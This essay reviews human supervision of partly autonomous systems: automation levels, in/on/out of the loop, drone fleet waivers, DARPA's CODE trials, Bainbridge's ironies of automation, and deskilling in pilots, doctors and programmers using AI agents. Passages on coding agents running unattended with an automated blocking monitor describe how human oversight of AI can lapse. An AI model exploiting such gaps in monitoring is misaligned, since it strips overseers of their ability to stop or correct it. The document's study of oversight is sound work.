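# Human supervision of partly autonomous systems and the burden it places on operators

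## What changes for the operator when a system governs itself

In human supervision of a partly autonomous system, a machine carries out some of its tasks by itself while a person, the operator, remains in charge of it. Operators work in power plant control rooms, airliner cockpits, missile batteries, and the remote centres that support driverless taxis. Since the arrival of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's instructions, many programmers and office workers have done the same sort of work without the job title.

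Engineers usually automate a task because a machine does it faster or more cheaply, or because the place is too dangerous for people. The operator's job does not shrink in proportion. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) write in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A pilot who no longer holds the aircraft level by hand has to tell the autopilot what altitude to hold, notice any drift, work out the cause, and perhaps take back the controls. The supervisory burden is this remaining work of instructing, watching, diagnosing, deciding and stepping in. Researchers disagree about how demanding it is and whether people can do it well.

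### Autonomy within limits

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, addressed the meaning of autonomy in a 2012 report. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* defines it as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. Designers set those boundaries in software beforehand, and the machine adjusts what it does only within them. This engineering sense is narrower than the everyday one, in which an autonomous machine decides for itself what to do.

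Because the definition attaches autonomy to an action, a machine can be autonomous in some tasks and not in others. A military drone can fly itself home after losing its radio link while people still choose everything its camera looks at. Flying home is an autonomous function, a task that the drone carries out and adjusts by itself within set limits, while the crew handles other tasks. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the design standard of the US aviation regulator, the FAA, also defines automation by function, as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out.

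The Defense Science Board recommended that the Pentagon stop grading machines by "level of autonomy". It pointed out that one system can sit at several levels at once, and that the grades led designers to focus on the computer rather than on the computer and operator together. The Board also wrote that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level. This is true in the weak sense that somebody chose the limits and somebody switched the machine on, but it does not follow that anybody could stop it in the middle of a mistake.

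### From steering to supervising

Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from research on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people might direct distant vehicles and mechanical arms with varying amounts of help from a computer. For example, to take a nut off a bolt with an experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the same period, the operator guided the arm to the nut once and then entered a short program: grasp, turn half a circle, pull. If the arm met resistance above a set level, the nut was still on its thread, so the program repeated the turn. Otherwise, the nut was free and the program ended.

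Engineers call such a cycle of sensing, comparing and correcting a control loop. When an operator moves an arm by hand, the loop runs through the operator's eyes and muscles. In the nut program, the computer closed the loop, and the operator set the goal and watched from outside it. This arrangement is called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes operators who set the initial conditions for a computer, receive information from it and adjust it "intermittently", while the computer runs its own loop through sensors and effectors. The paper adds that supervisory control reduces manual control but still depends on human decisions and is vulnerable to errors in them.

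Thomas Sheridan, the engineer behind most of these definitions, divided the supervisor's role into five tasks, which Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) set out in order in *Human control of AI systems*:

- **Planning** comes before the machine starts. The operator decides what the task is and how to do it (this nut, by turning and pulling).
- **Teaching** means putting the plan into a form that the computer can execute. On the undersea arm the operator pressed dedicated buttons; with an AI agent the operator writes instructions in ordinary language.
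- **Monitoring** is watching the automatic action to check that it goes to plan, and detecting failures.
- **Intervening** covers the routine resumption of control once the machine has reached its goal, and also the interruption of the machine in an emergency, to give it a new goal or a new procedure.
- **Learning** is drawing on the experience to plan and teach better next time.

Other versions of the list separate diagnosing from intervening, which is useful because an operator who sees that something is wrong does not yet know what, and the right response to a failed sensor may be the wrong one to a jammed motor. Intervening also involved extra work from the start. The MIT operator could halt the arm by pressing a button or pulling on the control stick, but by then the stick and the distant arm might be in different positions, and the operator had to realign them before steering by hand.

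### How much the machine does, and which part

Sheridan and Verplank's report also contained a scale of ten levels, which later writers have copied and altered. At level 1 the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer works out the options, and at level 3 it also recommends one. At level 5 it selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, while at level 6 it tells the human what it has selected in plenty of time to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards. At level 10 it also determines whether to do the job at all and whether to tell the human.

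People can use the scale to say quickly how much a machine does, but it helps them little in choosing a level for a particular job. A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Tsamados and colleagues report that the scale's standing has declined, even among the people who created it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this second difficulty by splitting any task into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A hospital monitor may collect and interpret a patient's readings automatically but leave every decision to a nurse. A factory robot may only act, carrying out a decision that an engineer made earlier.

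The effect on the operator depends on which combination of tasks the machine performs. When a machine gathers and analyses the information and a person decides, the person relies on the machine's summary. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One gave military users detailed, lightly filtered data. The other presented the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the choices. In preliminary results, users generally agreed that the detailed display overworked them, but felt that the graphical one left out too much for them to understand the problem. This is early evidence from a single task, but it illustrates a trade-off that recurs wherever software does the analysis, with operators having less to read but also knowing less about the problem.

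### In, on and out of the loop

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the most important boundary on the ten-step scale lies between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the system cannot act until a person approves. At level 6, it runs by default, and the person can divert or stop it.

*Human in the loop* usually means that the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or change what it does. With a *human out of the loop*, no person can intervene in time. If the operator faints, a system with a human in the loop never takes the action, while a system with a human on the loop goes ahead as it would have with the operator's full agreement.

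Military engineers call the same pair management by consent and management by exception. The Patriot air defence system had both modes in March and April 2003, when its batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. In semi-automatic mode, Cummings and colleagues explain, an operator had to approve a launch. In automatic mode, the operator could veto any launch but had about 15 seconds to do so, which they judge too short to tell false targets from real ones and friends from enemies. Crews typically left the system in automatic mode.

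Because autonomy belongs to individual functions, these three positions do too. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for routing, and out of the loop during emergency braking, though someone may have set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

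Writers use these terms much less consistently than the definitions suggest. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces *human in the loop* to at least three origins. In aviation, the phrase refers to a user who must prevent unintended harm, and in the debate on autonomous weapons, to a person who authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, it refers to people whose feedback helps to train a model, which need not involve supervision. Writers on AI policy often use it in all these senses at once.

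*Out of the loop* is also ambiguous. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a control loop, which carries instructions back to a machine, from an information loop, such as the one people mean when they keep a colleague "in the loop" by email. Psychologists who write about out-of-the-loop operators mostly use the second sense, meaning that the operators have lost track of what the system is doing. An operator with a working stop button can therefore be on the loop according to the design documents but out of the information loop.

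Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the loop metaphor for systems that only produce decisions, such as a program that scores people, because no instruction returns from the decision to its sources and so there is no loop to be in. They have a point about scoring programs. But a drone or a car has a loop, since it senses, acts and senses again, and they accept Sheridan's robots as a genuine case. The metaphor is tolerable if one asks, for each function, what happens when the person does nothing and how long the person has to act.

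Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that generative AI today has a human in the loop by default, approving what the system does. Many expected the human to move on the loop, monitoring the system and intervening when necessary, as confidence grows. One interviewee from the energy industry spoke of the possibility to "incrementally release the human". In a defence surveillance case, national law prohibited this change for lethal decisions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) expects after-the-fact review of AI agents to become more common because it lets people cover more activity. A reviewer who reads an agent's logs later can correct its future behaviour, but was out of the loop when it took the logged actions.

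### One delivery drone under three arrangements

A small delivery drone makes the change in the operator's work easier to see. Imagine a ten-minute flight from a depot to a back garden, where the drone descends and lowers a parcel. The aircraft and the route stay the same in all three versions, and only the division of work differs. (Even in the first, software sets the speed of each rotor, so "by hand" is already a matter of degree.)

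| Arrangement | What the operator must perceive | What the operator must know | What the operator must do | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand | Position, height, speed, drift in the wind, obstacles, battery | How the drone responds to the controls; the route and the rules of the air | Steer, correct, descend, release the parcel | Continuously |
| Needs consent before each manoeuvre | The request, and the scene it concerns | What the drone's sensors can miss; where the manoeuvre will lead | Approve or refuse; after a refusal, give another instruction | At each request, say every 30 seconds |
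| Acts unless stopped | Any sign of trouble, with no request to prompt a look | Which manoeuvre is under way, what comes next, how long is left to stop it | Nearly always nothing; on rare occasions stop the drone, find the fault and recover | Watching throughout; acting perhaps once in weeks |

Inspection drones are a working example of the third row. In the supervised mode described in *A Collaborative Approach for Surface Inspection Using Aerial Robots and Computer Vision*, the operator specifies the area to cover and how to explore it, then watches while the drone flies the mission and sends reports.

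Suppose that a thin wire hangs across the garden, six metres up, and the drone's cameras don't detect it. Suppose also that something like this happens once in 500 flights. A pilot flying by hand is already watching the garden, because steering requires it, and has the drone's speed and height in mind. Seeing the wire and climbing away from it are part of what the pilot has been doing for the previous nine minutes.

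Under the consent arrangement, with 20 requests per flight, only one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and it looks like the others. The drone hovers until the operator answers, so the operator can study the picture for half a minute, though this uses some battery.

If the drone acts unless stopped, the operator watches 500 flights, which take about 83 hours or two full working weeks, and has to intervene once. When the drone begins that descent from 30 metres at three metres a second, it will reach the wire in eight seconds. In that time the operator has to see the wire, realise that the drone has not detected it, and press the stop button. The second step is difficult because, from above, a drone about to hit a wire looks much like one about to pass beside it. Once stopped, the drone hovers over somebody's garden with a parcel underneath, and the operator, who has not steered anything for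 a fortnight, must choose between sending it home, finding another spot and landing it by hand.

The third arrangement takes almost none of the flying effort that the first did. The wire is just as dangerous, though, and someone still has to detect it, understand what has gone wrong and recover. The third operator no longer has the steady activity that kept a pilot ready to do this. An employer will want to use the saved effort, most obviously by giving the same person more drones. *Human Supervisory Control*, a laboratory page from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, notes that supervisors can be overloaded by many vehicles or bored by a highly automated system that needs little from them.

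Whether eight seconds are enough depends partly on the drone and partly on the operator. The operator's ability to respond in time depends on how much their detection of problems has declined after hours without an incident (the vigilance decrement), how well they understand what the drone is doing and will do next (situation awareness), and how many other drones they are supervising, since there is a maximum number one person can supervise at once (the fan-out). A stop button and a person beside it are easy to provide, but their presence doesn't show whether the person could use the button in time. Under what conditions is the person on the loop a working safeguard?

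## The view that autonomy relieves operators and lets one person oversee many systems

People who plan drone fleets say that the operator who watches 500 deliveries in order to stop one has too little to do. They argue that one person can supervise several drones if each needs help only once a fortnight, and can spend the quiet hours deciding where to send them. On this view, the burden of supervision is real but light, and it gets lighter with every function that engineers automate.

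### From one machine per person to many

The argument begins with manual control, which requires an operator to correct a vehicle from moment to moment. Nobody can do that for long with two vehicles in different places, so a fleet of 50 hand-flown drones needs 50 operators at a time, and several times that number in total if it flies around the clock.

Suppose each drone can hold its height, follow a route and return when its battery runs low. The operator then only has to set goals, make decisions the designers reserved for a person, and deal with anything the software can't handle. Between these tasks, the operator can focus on the purpose of the mission or supervise more drones. The maximum number of drones, called the fan-out, depends on how long each one can operate alone and how long each interruption lasts.

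Military planners wanted autonomy both to relieve operators and to let one person oversee many systems. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) describes a Pentagon plan in which one person, helped by automation, would do the work of two or three and track several missions instead of one vehicle's instruments. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) expected battles with hundreds of unmanned vehicles and suggested borrowing methods from call centres to keep up with them.

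The review also contains some experimental support. In a study by Chen and Joyner, participants worked as gunners, finding and firing on targets, while supervising a ground robot and answering messages from their crew. Their performance fell when they had too many tasks at once. When the robot was semi-autonomous, they could concentrate on the harder tasks and step in only when the robot needed them. This is good evidence that autonomy frees attention, but each person had only one robot, so the study doesn't show that they could have supervised a second. In another experiment in the review, by Manzey and colleagues, an automated aid for diagnosing faults improved participants' performance on both the diagnosis and a side task, but about half of them followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong.

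For delivery companies the argument is mostly about cost. Zipline's *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones*, written before 2024, argues for a single control room in North Carolina overseeing flights across the country. Zipline planned to launch drones from docks on the sides of buildings, and one of its managers pointed out that it could never post an operator at each of hundreds or thousands of such sites. Control room staff monitor the weather and the health of the whole network, and can override a drone's path if, for example, another aircraft appears unexpectedly. Zipline compares the room to an air traffic control centre. The comparison is a little flattering, because airliners have pilots on board to deal with an engine fire, while a delivery drone has only its software and the person in the control room.

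Programmers who use AI agents make the same argument from experience. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) explains why the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, no longer asks users by default to approve every command. Approval keeps a human in the loop, but it slows the work once sessions last for hours or several run at once. A second program now checks each action and blocks those that look harmful, and Anthropic reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than before. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually keeps three or four sessions going and will "just check in when I need to". One of Zhou's agents ran from ten at night until five in the morning and left three proposed code changes to review.

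This is a company's account of its own product, based on satisfied customers. Like the drone planners, the company says one person can run more machines because each one interrupts less often. The account also shows how easily human supervision "on the loop" can lapse. If Zhou was asleep during the overnight run, nobody was in a position to stop the agent, and the run depended on automatic checks, such as the blocking program and the settings Nuro's engineers use to forbid the most dangerous commands.

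### CODE: one commander, several aircraft

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to build the military version in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment. DARPA's summary, *CODE*, gives the aim as replacing several operators per unmanned aircraft with one mission commander for all the aircraft on a mission. While the radio link held, the aircraft would assess their own condition and surroundings and recommend joint actions for the commander to approve or reject. If an enemy jammed the link, they would carry on towards the objectives the commander had already set. Before the programme, a drone that lost contact fell back on its last programmed mission.

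The trials took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests in which a commander gave objectives to as many as six real and 24 simulated aircraft. The aircraft then divided up the work, searched for targets and engaged them in simulation, including some that appeared without warning, while the testers denied them communications and GPS for long periods. In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six real aircraft flew with up to 14 simulated ones. DARPA (2019) reports that they met their objectives even with communications offline.

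These results are good evidence that a group of aircraft could keep working sensibly without anyone directing it, which must be true before a person can look away. They are much weaker evidence about the commander. Nobody was supervising during the most impressive part of the trials, and DARPA's accounts contain no measurements of the commander's workload, no count of the recommendations that needed an answer, and no record of mistakes in answering them.

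The final demonstration also calls for caution because a whole mission team sat in the operations centre, though some of its work was running the test. The real aircraft were stand-ins with about a tenth of the speed and performance of those DARPA had in mind, so the trials don't show how one commander would cope with the faster ones. DARPA's part in the programme ended in 2019, and the Navy took over the software. Simulated teams have since grown much larger, reaching 200 aircraft in *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), but a larger simulated team doesn't show how a person would cope with supervising it either.

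### One pilot and several small drones under US rules

The FAA's standing rule for small drones allows each pilot to operate only one at a time. A company or police force that wants one pilot to operate several has to apply for a waiver, which the FAA may grant if automation and monitoring systems keep the risk down.

Until recently, waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight also assumed one pilot per drone, which DroneXL (2026) describes as ruinous for anyone running a large fleet. In *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, Player and Stoltz report that the Las Vegas police received approval in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee up to four drones made by their employer, Skydio. The New York Power Authority followed in January 2026, and 12 more public safety agencies in March, under a streamlined process.

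According to Player and Stoltz, the FAA's central question was how one pilot could supervise several aircraft without making flights less safe. Skydio responded with more automation: its drones steer themselves around buildings and terrain, return on their own if the battery runs low or the connection drops, and release a parachute if they go out of control. In one modest use they describe, a pilot watching an emergency sends for a second drone to relieve the first, and the software flies the replacement out and the first drone back. The pilot then has two aircraft in the air but only one scene to think about. Supervising four power-line inspections at once is harder, since any of the four may need attention.

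Skydio also gave the pilot buttons that command the whole fleet, for example to descend if a helicopter approaches. The argument for sharing one person among many machines is weaker when their problems arrive together. Bad weather, a low-flying aircraft or a software fault may affect all of them at once, and a pilot who could easily handle four separate problems in a day may not manage four in the same minute. The fleet-wide buttons help if all four drones need the same response.

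A waiver that lets one person operate more aircraft can come with many conditions. DroneXL notes that the announcement of the police approvals didn't include their conditions, but the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) lists the conditions for the delivery company Manna, in force since August. One pilot may operate up to ten drones. They must follow routes planned in advance, below 210 feet and inside an electronic boundary, and the control station must alert the pilot if a drone crosses the boundary, loses its link or starts to perform badly. Each drone needs a separate system to bring it safely to an end point if its controls fail, and a fault in one must not affect the others. The waiver doesn't authorize a delivery business with ten drones per pilot, because it bars Manna from carrying other people's goods for payment.

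Zipline (2026) lists a higher ratio, 100 aircraft to one pilot, among its "key enabling approvals", alongside more than 2.3 million commercial deliveries without an injury or death. That ratio is the maximum allowed, and few pilots can be overseeing close to 100 aircraft at once. Zipline makes about 3,000 deliveries a day, so even if every flight lasted an hour, an average of 125 aircraft would be in the air across all seven countries where it operates.

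A general rule may soon replace some of this case-by-case permission. The FAA proposed the rule, Part 108, in August 2025, and Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that it had been under White House review since July. For now, drone deliveries run under the rules for air carriers, and the FAA expects deliveries under Part 108 to start one to two years after the final rule comes out.

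Part 108 as proposed would not set a general number of drones per person. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the agency would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case. The rule would, however, change who supervises. Larger operators would appoint "flight coordinators" to oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, and these coordinators would not need a pilot's certificate. Not requiring a certificate makes sense if the job has become supervision, but a coordinator who intervenes may have no flying skill to fall back on and would depend on the drone being able to carry out their orders.

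### Where the work goes

Critics of this view reply that autonomy moves work around more than it removes it. Their favourite example is the military aircraft usually called "unmanned". When DARPA set up CODE, it complained that most of these aircraft needed continuous control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, who points the cameras, with "numerous" analysts to study what the aircraft sent back. The aircraft also needed mechanics to keep them airworthy. Because they can film for hours, they also add to the amount of footage people have to watch.

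DARPA gives no figure for the analysts, and ratios of aircraft to pilots leave out both analysts and mechanics. A better ratio saves only piloting labour. If piloting is a share *p* of all the labour behind a flight, and each pilot goes from one aircraft to *n* with nothing else changed, the saving is *p*(1 − 1/*n*) of the total. Where piloting is a fifth of the labour, four aircraft per pilot would save 15 per cent, and 100 per pilot would save just under 20. Almost all of the benefit comes from the first few aircraft. Where piloting is four fifths of the labour, as it might be for a cheap delivery drone, the same ratios would save 60 and 79 per cent. These shares are invented, but they suggest why a delivery company would push for very high ratios while an air force with many analysts might gain little from them.

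A drone-to-pilot ratio leaves out much of the work that Manna's waiver requires. Before operations begin, the pilot has to survey the site for obstacles, check the radio signal along the entire route and write a risk assessment. Somebody has to test the boundary and termination systems before every flight, check the parachutes for known defects within the previous week, keep a maintenance log for each aircraft and fly a test after each repair. Somebody also has to watch the launch area to keep bystanders out. Most of these tasks grow with the number of aircraft or sites, however few pilots there are. The FAA also holds Manna to the crew numbers in its application, so the number of drones per employee may be lower than the ten per pilot.

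With AI agents, much of the work moves to before and after the run. Nuro's engineers have to decide beforehand which commands to forbid, and Zhou still reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code one at a time before they go out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he goes back to checking every step when an agent touches live infrastructure. The seven hours of unattended work also require some human attention, because somebody has to read the three code changes in the morning. Reading them may well take less time than writing them would have, in which case Zhou is better off.

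Cook and Smallman point out that adding software to monitor the other software, an obvious way to relieve an overstretched supervisor, gives the supervisor one more system to monitor. They also note that the control stations of their day already had trouble supporting one vehicle per operator, and that an attempt to give Predator crews more than one aircraft had limited success.

Defenders of the view reasonably reply that aircraft needing continuous control have little autonomy, so their large crews show what happens without it. Giving a pilot more aircraft before automating the flying was bound to disappoint. Staffing should fall as machines take over each function, starting with steering, then navigation, routine checks and eventually the first look through the video.

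The evidence mostly supports this view for steering and navigation. Chen and colleagues found that, in many cases, people could effectively supervise fewer vehicles when those vehicles demanded more manual operation. The police waivers also support it, since the FAA went from allowing one drone per pilot to allowing four after Skydio had automated more of the flying. But the waivers are only permissions, and Skydio's account includes no measurements of how busy the pilots are or how many people the agencies employ per hour of flight. For maintenance and image analysis, the claim that autonomy relieves operators is still largely a forecast. Automating the flying does not shorten the video analysts have to review, and if software reviews it instead, they will rely on its summary.

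Autonomy relieves operators of steering, and under tight conditions one person can already take charge of several small drones. The claim that total staffing falls in proportion is much weaker. Automation also removes routine work first, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that this leaves people with the work they are worst placed to do.

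## The view that supervision is work people do badly

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is a five-page paper, mostly about process plants such as chemical works and power stations, where operators keep temperatures, flows and pressures within limits. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper by late 2016.

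### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers who consider operators slow and unreliable will try to remove them from the plant, but operators keep the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. Bainbridge calls these "an arbitrary collection of tasks", because nobody chose them to suit a person. The tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong, including when the designers caused the fault.

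Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with few adjustments. A novice overshoots and then corrects too far, so the process swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that people lose such skills when they stop using them, especially the timing and size of their corrections, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. That operator will struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. And because people take over when something is already wrong, they need more skill then than on an ordinary day.

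Operators also need to know how the plant behaves. People learn this by trying things and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace, and they recall best what they use often. In 1983, many operators of automated plants had learned the job by running the plant by hand. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants depended on those skills, and that the next generation of operators would not have them.

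Vigilance experiments suggest that people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's most original point is that a person monitoring a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't redo its calculations in time to see whether it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and that judgement is a poor test if the engineers chose a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

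This argument is too strong as a general rule, because some results are much easier to check than to produce. The supervisor of a delivery drone can see that it is about to hit a wire without being able to calculate a better route. The argument works best where the only way to check an answer is to work it out again, as when a computer balances dozens of flows in a refinery.

Operators get practice in thinking about the process when a system raises frequent alarms, but not when it hardly ever fails, so their employer then has to provide the practice in some other way. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training. This counts against the hope that better automation will allow cheaper supervisors, as the proposed US drone rule would by letting flight coordinators work without a pilot's certificate.

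Supervision also makes the operator's job worse. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She describes pure monitoring as very boring but very responsible work, with no chance to gain or keep the abilities needed to handle the responsibility.

*From Here to Autonomy* (2017), by the engineer Mica Endsley, describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of what is going on, and less likely to be able to take over, as designers make a system more autonomous and reliable. The skills Bainbridge wrote about fade over months or years, but operators can lose situation awareness within a single shift, so even a well-practised operator may be unprepared to take over.

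Better automation can make the whole system safer even if it makes the operator worse at handling failures. Suppose that a machine fails once in 100 runs and its operator recovers from nine failures out of ten, so that one run in 1,000 ends badly. Engineers improve the machine until it fails once in 10,000 runs, but the operator, now out of practice and paying less attention, recovers from only half of the failures. One run in 20,000 then ends badly, which is 20 times better than before. A manager who assumed that the operator still recovered from nine in ten would promise one bad run in 100,000, underestimating the risk by a factor of five. In this invented example, the operator's decline is a reason to rely less on the operator as a safeguard, but not a reason to keep the less reliable machine.

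### Airline pilots without their automation

Bainbridge assumed that unused skills fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested this on 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. In a NASA simulator, the pilots flew with and without the systems that normally do much of the work: the autopilot, the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and the flight management computer, which handles navigation. A second pilot carried out orders but offered no advice.

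The researchers also gave the pilots three instrument faults and secretly switched off the warnings that would have identified them. The table shows some of the results without automation. An altitude deviation is one of more than 300 feet, and a speed deviation is one of more than 10 knots.

| Skill | Task | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand flying | Stay on course during arrival | 1 of 48 assignments |
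| Hand flying | Hold the assigned altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Hand flying | Hold the assigned speed during arrival | 7 of 48 assignments |
| Navigation | Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Navigation | Recognise the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Navigation | Fly the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Handling faults | Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |
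| Handling faults | Avoid a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 pilots |

The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well. During arrival with the autopilot on, the same pilots made no course errors, one altitude error and four speed errors, and the differences from hand flying were not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 reported practising at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The pilots had more trouble in the hurried climb after an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

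The mental tasks went much worse. Nearly all the pilots could still tune the old radio beacons and fly to one. Their errors came from failing to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, and only one pilot made none of the navigation errors the researchers counted. When faults occurred, almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but five didn't compare the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude.

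The study had no comparison group and no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. False airspeed readings are hard for anybody. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues describe, gives a better measure of loss because the pilots were trained to a known standard and tested again after four months without flying. It also found hand-eye skills largely intact and mental skills considerably worse. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), however, cites a study that found automation eroding airline pilots' fine-motor skills.

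Bainbridge expected both sorts of skill to fade. If the mental sort fades faster, that is bad for supervisors, who need to know where the machine is, what it should do next and whether its instruments are right, even if they never touch the controls. Supervising could keep these skills fresh if pilots followed the computer's navigation step by step, as they are supposed to. When the researchers asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about, those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). These pilots may have lost the skill because they had stopped following along on ordinary flights, or they may equally have been less attentive navigators all along. A single test can't separate the two explanations.

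### Doctors who had got used to AI

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

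The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards on the days without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

If AI caused this, three months were enough to make doctors with an average of 27 years' experience worse at finding adenomas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections to that explanation: the two groups of patients differed, nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of advanced adenomas found did not fall. Poland had also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres nearly doubled the number of colonoscopies by taking more patients from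 their waiting lists. Even with the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before. Something else about the later period, such as the patients or the pace of work, could therefore have reduced detection.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent in the three periods, with no significant change. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with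 AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for the mix of patients, their results in the first and last periods hardly differed. The software helped these seven while they used it, but apparently had no lasting effect on their skill.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm might be temporary. That would reassure a hospital considering giving up its software. It would reassure a supervisor less, because supervisors, like the Polish doctors, rely on the machine most of the time and have to manage without it at short notice. An airline captain whose autopilot fails, for example, has to fly manually without a period of practice first.

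Experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, though ordinary experience over the three years could have hidden a small loss. These doctors were still steering the camera and looking at every image, so they were much more involved than many supervisors are.

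### Programmers and AI agents

Programmers who delegate to AI agents are less directly involved in their work than the doctors are. Most of the 2026 experiments on these programmers measure learning or understanding, which are related to skill loss but different from it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior engineers complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Anthropic reports that those who used an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, while those who coded by hand averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on debugging, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code most needs. The assistant saved about two minutes out of 25, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more on the quiz, while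 those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an actual agent by asking 54 computer science students to build a web-based variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. One group had an agent, running on the older model GPT-4.1, that edited the code directly. The other had a chatbot that offered only short generic examples, so its users had to write the code themselves.

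People who used the agent finished faster and their games met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. They could review every edit before accepting it, and those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code least. When both groups then had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the better code they had started with.

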